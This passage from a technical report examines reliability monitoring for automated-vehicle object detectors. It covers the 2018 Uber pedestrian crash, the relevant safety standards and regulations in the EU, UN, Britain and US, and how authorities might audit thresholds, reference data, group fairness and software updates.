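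According to *Blind Spot*, an article about the crash, each change reset the tracking, so the system did not recognise that she was moving into its path. This can be consistent with the NTSB's account if the system kept following her but discarded her earlier positions when predicting where she would go.

A prototype check might have flagged her, or it might have found a good match with "pedestrian" or "bicyclist". But the label kept changing, so a monitor that counts label changes within a track could, without using any features, have warned that the label was unreliable.

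The right response to a low score depends on what is in doubt. The woman's class was uncertain, but several seconds of tracking were strong evidence that something was there, so deleting the detection would have been the worst response. The system should have kept her earlier positions whatever the label, and used her movement to predict her path. It could also have predicted a path for each plausible class and planned for the most dangerous one.

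The vehicle should also have slowed down. It hit her at 39 miles per hour, or 17.4 metres per second. At that speed, it was about 98 metres away when it first detected her. If a monitor had waited one second to pool ten frames, 80 metres would have remained. Moderate braking at 3 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in about 50 metres, so a pooled warning would have come early enough even without emergency braking.

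Her criticality was high even without counting her movement. Suppose she was 8 metres to the side of the vehicle's path when the system first detected her. With the limits used earlier, a stationary object there would get κ_d = 0, κ_r = 0.84 and κ_t = 0.51, so κ would be 0.92. A planner that combined an unstable label with this value would have had good reason to brake gently. It would also brake for many harmless people at the roadside, so engineers would have to measure how often it does so in ordinary traffic.

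A better score would not have helped if the vehicle was not allowed to act on it. The NTSB found that the system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed not to apply emergency braking when this could only make a crash less severe. It relied on the operator, who was looking down. If the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to respond and then slowed the car at 7 metres per second squared, the impact speed would have fallen by nearly half. *Blind Spot* reports that Uber's developers had disabled emergency steering and braking because these functions behaved erratically, so false alarms may have contributed to the car's failure to respond.

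Uber later changed its software and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019).

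## What standards and regulators ask for

The main laws and standards for automated driving require manufacturers to show that the vehicle is safe, and mostly let them choose the evidence about its detector. None appears to require a reliability score for single detections or a comparison with class prototypes, but a prototype check could help a manufacturer meet some of the requirements.

### Voluntary standards

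The table lists the standards that matter most for perception. The last column shows where a reliability score would fit, although the standards do not prescribe one.

| Document | Subject | Where a score could fit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems | Plausibility check on a component's output |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards from systems that work as designed but perform inadequately | Search for conditions that cause errors, and monitoring after release |
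| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI components in road vehicles | Safety measures during operation |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Design and testing of whole automated driving systems | Supporting evidence in the safety case |
| UL 4600 (2020, third edition 2023) | Content of safety cases for autonomous vehicles | Safety performance indicator |

A detector that labels a giraffe "horse" has no fault under ISO 26262 if its hardware and software work as specified. The error falls under ISO 21448 instead. Developers who follow that standard look for triggering conditions, such as fog or low sun, and reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified yet. Beemelmanns and colleagues remark that neither standard was designed for black-box systems. ISO/PAS 8800 fills part of this gap with guidance on training data, safety arguments for AI and measures during operation. A check for unfamiliar inputs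 is one possible measure during operation, but the developer has to justify choosing it.

UL 4600 comes closest to naming a score. Herd and Heinemann explain that it ties safety performance indicators to claims in the safety case. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it violates the claim. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as accidents. Leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, give earlier warning.

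A manufacturer could define such an indicator with a prototype check. For the claim "the detector is familiar with the road users on its routes", the indicator might be the share of tracks that the check flags each day, with a threshold of 8%. Because this share combines many detections, it can be useful even if single scores are too noisy to act on. The manufacturer would still have to show that 8% is a sensible threshold.

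### EU approval rules

In the EU, a manufacturer needs approval from a national authority before it can sell a new vehicle type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets legally binding rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route or as self-parking cars.

Its definition of operational safety covers hazards from false and missed detections, as well as from fog, rain, shadows and sunlight. The system must detect and respond to relevant objects, such as wheelchair users, debris and lost cargo. A manufacturer therefore can't dismiss a wheelchair user as a rare case outside the detector's classes.

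The system must also recognise when it is leaving the conditions it was designed for, which include rain, snow, fog and light intensity. At the boundary, the vehicle has to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means stopping in a safe place. A monitor for the whole image, such as Becker and colleagues' degradation monitor, suits this requirement better than a prototype check on single boxes, because the prototype check reacts to fog and to unfamiliar objects in much the same way.

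To prove compliance, the manufacturer submits a description of the system and its safety concept. A supporting hazard analysis has to cover cases in which the vehicle's perception of its surroundings is wrong, and the documentation must list the parameters that the system monitors. If a planner brakes because of a low prototype score, the score should appear in that list. The manufacturer keeps the confidential analysis on its own premises but must let the authority inspect it and preserve it for ten years after production ends.

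The authority checks the argument by sampling. It also tests the vehicle on a track and in traffic, including scenarios with objects that are hard to detect. But the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. Neither the performance requirements nor the rules for assessing the safety concept mention scores for single detections or class prototypes.

### UN rules

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping, where the car drives itself within its lane and the driver takes over on request. It requires the system to detect when weather or other conditions shorten its sensors' range and to respond, for example by slowing down. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) groups Regulation 157 with driver assistance, whereas the European Commission treats it as a rule for automated vehicles.

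UN Regulation 185, a broader text on automated driving systems, was not yet in force in early December 2026. Countries that belong to a 1958 agreement on vehicle approval voted for it unanimously in June, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, then gave them six months to object. The regulation takes effect unless more than one-fifth of the 62 members, or at least 13, object.

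The United States, Canada and China are not parties to the 1958 agreement. They were among 13 countries that voted for a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, under a separate 1998 agreement. An approval in one of these countries does not automatically count in the others.

UN News (2026) lists manufacturers' main duties under the new rules. They must have an audited safety management system and credible test environments, monitor vehicles after release, and equip them to store safety-relevant data. Inside Global Tech adds that the rules contain no fixed test procedures. The manufacturer must show in a safety case that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Neither summary mentions scores for detections.

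Guidance may make the duties more specific. *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), from the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs, describes a draft on the evidence that manufacturers should supply. A British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) identifies gaps to fill in Regulation 185, where some requirements have no matching provision for assessment.

### The AI Act, Britain and the United States

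The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to vehicles mostly indirectly. Article 2(2) exempts AI in products under EU vehicle-approval law from most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Article 109 instead obliges the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules for AI used as a safety component. These requirements include record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and could lead to rules on detector monitoring, but "take into account" leaves the Commission much freedom.

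Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for the way an authorised vehicle drives. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, without assigning blame. It leaves most technical detail to later regulations and does not specify how a detector should report uncertainty.

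In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, and federal law does not require approval before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate suspected defects and order recalls. Its Standing General Order, issued in 2021 and amended in 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. These reports describe the crash and do not routinely include detector output, though NHTSA can demand further records in an investigation. The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, can only recommend changes.

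NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency opened a year-long public consultation on 31 July 2026, and possible topics include safety cases and data monitoring. Anyone who wants regulators to consider reliability scores could propose them there.

Researchers sometimes present their methods as a response to regulators' needs. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that perception systems need interfaces that show uncertainty to authorities, operators and developers. They appeal mainly to ethics guidelines and voluntary frameworks, so this is their view of what authorities should want, not a legal requirement. Their published calibration error would also not be enough for an authority, because it excludes every detection with a confidence below 0.3.

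### Reconstructing an incident

An investigator could use logged scores to find out whether the vehicle had any warning that a detection was unreliable. The records the European Commission requires are too coarse for this. They cover 17 types of event, such as a detected collision or the start of emergency braking, but not individual detections. Their time stamps are accurate to within one second either way, and the detector in the earlier example, at 200 detections per second, produces 400 in that two-second window. If the system does not detect a near miss with a person, there may be no record of it at all.

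The UN rules may provide more data for checking scores after an incident. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes work on a data store for both safety monitoring and incident investigation. A correction to the draft UN regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require vehicles to store images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after. An investigator with the exact software version, the class prototypes and the reference detections could run the detector again on these images and recompute the scores. This can fail if the vehicle stored compressed images, or images from fewer cameras than the detector used.

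Storing the features themselves would be safer, because the investigator could then compare them with any set of prototypes, including one that the manufacturer did not build. The detector in the example produces 2,800 detections in 14 seconds. Each feature consists of 2,048 four-byte numbers, so the features for those detections take up 23 megabytes.

After a crash, investigators can easily read too much into low scores. At about ten false flags per second, as in the same example, they will find flagged boxes before almost any crash. The relevant evidence is the score history of the object that the vehicle hit, compared with those of similar objects on uneventful drives. If the detector never drew a box around a pedestrian, there is no score history for that person, but the images may still show that the detector missed them.

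### Auditing thresholds and reference data

An assessor could check whether a manufacturer's alarm threshold delivers the false-alarm rate it claims. The assessor would need access to the threshold, the prototypes, the reference detections and the layer that supplies the features. The assessor would also need a record of the alternatives the manufacturer tried, because choosing among them after seeing the results can make the prototype check look better than it is.

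Suppose a manufacturer tries 20 combinations of layer and threshold, all with a true false-alarm rate of 5%, and measures each on a fresh set of 500 known objects. By chance, the measured rates will vary with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, and the lowest of the 20 will average about 3.2%. A manufacturer that reports only the lowest rate understates the true rate by more than a third, even though it has not invented any data.

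A manufacturer can also remove alarms by adding poor detections to the reference data. In the earlier example, 29 of 999 reference detections scored no higher than a traffic sign, which gave the sign a rank of 30/1,000 = 0.03 and triggered an alarm at the 5% level. If the manufacturer adds 50 blurred or mislabelled detections with even lower scores, the rank becomes 80/1,050 = 0.076 and the alarm disappears, even though the sign and the detector are the same.

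This manipulation is hard to distinguish from good practice. An engineer who adds 50 pedestrians in fog to the references also raises the ranks of unusual detections, and may be right to do so if the vehicle drives in fog. An assessor has to judge whether the added images match the conditions of use. Removing difficult references has the opposite effect, so the check flags more unknown objects. It also causes more false alarms, which stay hidden if the manufacturer removes difficult images from the test data too.

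One defence is to require the manufacturer to deposit the threshold, the choice of layer and a digital fingerprint of the reference data with the authority, which would then choose test images that the manufacturer has never seen. Another is to fix all candidate thresholds in advance and correct for how many there are, as Gogulapati's certificate does. Neither defence helps if the authority's images are unlike the roads where the vehicle will drive.

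The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) already divides decisions about testing self-parking cars between the manufacturer and the authority. The manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking function can detect and react to. The authority places this object on ramps and behind curves, and sets the pass criteria. A manufacturer could make these tests easier by declaring a larger object. It would gain little legally, because the car must still avoid collisions with all road users in its path. Even so, the authority should check the choice of object as well as the test result.

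### Comparing groups of road users

A check that flags 5% of all pedestrians may flag a much larger share of wheelchair users. To measure this, an assessor needs correct pedestrian detections labeled by group. The vehicle's log does not contain these labels, so people have to add them to stored images. In the EU, a label such as "wheelchair user" can count as sensitive health data if someone can link it to a person, which makes large collections harder to assemble.

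Small samples make the comparison less precise. If the check flags 12 of 100 wheelchair users, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 20%. This range assumes that the 100 detections show 100 different people.

Two groups can have equal false-alarm rates and still be protected unequally, because the rates cover only people the detector has found. Suppose the detector misses 20 of 100 wheelchair users and 5 of 100 other pedestrians, and the check wrongly flags 5% of the detected people in each group. Then 24 wheelchair users are either missed or flagged, compared with about 10 other pedestrians. An assessor should therefore count missed people as well as false alarms.

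An assessment also has to trace how a difference between groups affects driving. If the planner slows down for flagged pedestrians, more flags for wheelchair users may give them extra protection but also cause needless braking. If the planner deletes flagged boxes, the same difference puts wheelchair users in danger.

### Checking a software update

An update can make a detector worse at recognising some objects even if its average accuracy improves. The EU rules require every recorded event to identify the software that was running, which helps an assessor distinguish between versions. To compare two versions, the assessor needs both of them and a fixed collection of annotated images that includes unknown objects.

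The false-alarm rate alone is a poor guide to how well the check works after the network changes. A new network produces different features, so engineers have to rebuild the prototypes and the reference scores. The new conformal ranks will again flag about 5% of known objects, because the ranking procedure ensures this for any network. The share of unknown objects flagged could still fall from 56% to 40% without changing the false-alarm rate. If engineers keep the old prototypes, known objects may receive low scores only because the new network places them elsewhere in feature space.

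Smaller changes are harder to confirm. With 500 unknown objects in each of two separate tests, a fall from 56% to 50% is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Testing both versions on the same 500 objects usually makes the comparison more precise. The assessor also has to keep the images secret, or developers can tune each update to them.

Some proposals would leave such checks mainly to manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a Dutch presentation from October 2026 that suggests an "AI management system", in which companies would document how they collect data, test models and control changes. Authorities would not need special test procedures for AI or a new approval for each model update. Manufacturers could then release safety fixes faster, but an audit of the process could miss a harmful change that the manufacturer's own tests also missed.

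### Judging the whole vehicle

Many regulators prefer to judge the vehicle's behaviour rather than the detector's scores, since a pedestrian is safe if the car stops in time. The European Commission, for example, requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h in towns and on rural roads to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in full view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

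Good component scores do not guarantee such behaviour, because a planner can respond badly to a correct detection. A car with a mediocre detector can still pass if it slows down early for anything unclear, and many detection errors concern objects that do not affect any manoeuvre. Manufacturers might also optimise a required score in ways that reduce safety.

A rule about detections could also become outdated. Japan has asked the UN working group to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Such a model need not produce a list of boxes, so a prototype check may have nothing to score. Japan's paper also notes that the inner workings of these systems are hard to see, which makes it difficult to find the cause of an accident. Judging only behaviour would not solve that problem.

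The main weakness of whole-vehicle evidence is that serious crashes are rare. The EU regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative target. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running ten hours a day would need five and a half years, and the software would change many times in that time. Simulation and track tests are faster, but they cover only the scenarios someone thought to include.

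Near misses provide earlier evidence without relying on component scores. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission study of driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 88.3, and time to collision with an AUROC of 83.2. These measures also work for end-to-end systems. But they indicate a problem only once a situation has become risky, whereas a rise in unfamiliar detections might reveal a new type of vehicle on the road before anything dangerous happens.

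Whether it would do so is an open question, because none of the tests of prototype checks described so far links the share of flagged detections to later crashes or near misses. Until someone shows such a link, authorities have good reason to base approval on the vehicle's behaviour. They should still demand the scores, thresholds and reference data when a manufacturer's safety case relies on them, because behaviour in a limited number of tests cannot show that the monitor will work when an unfamiliar object appears.
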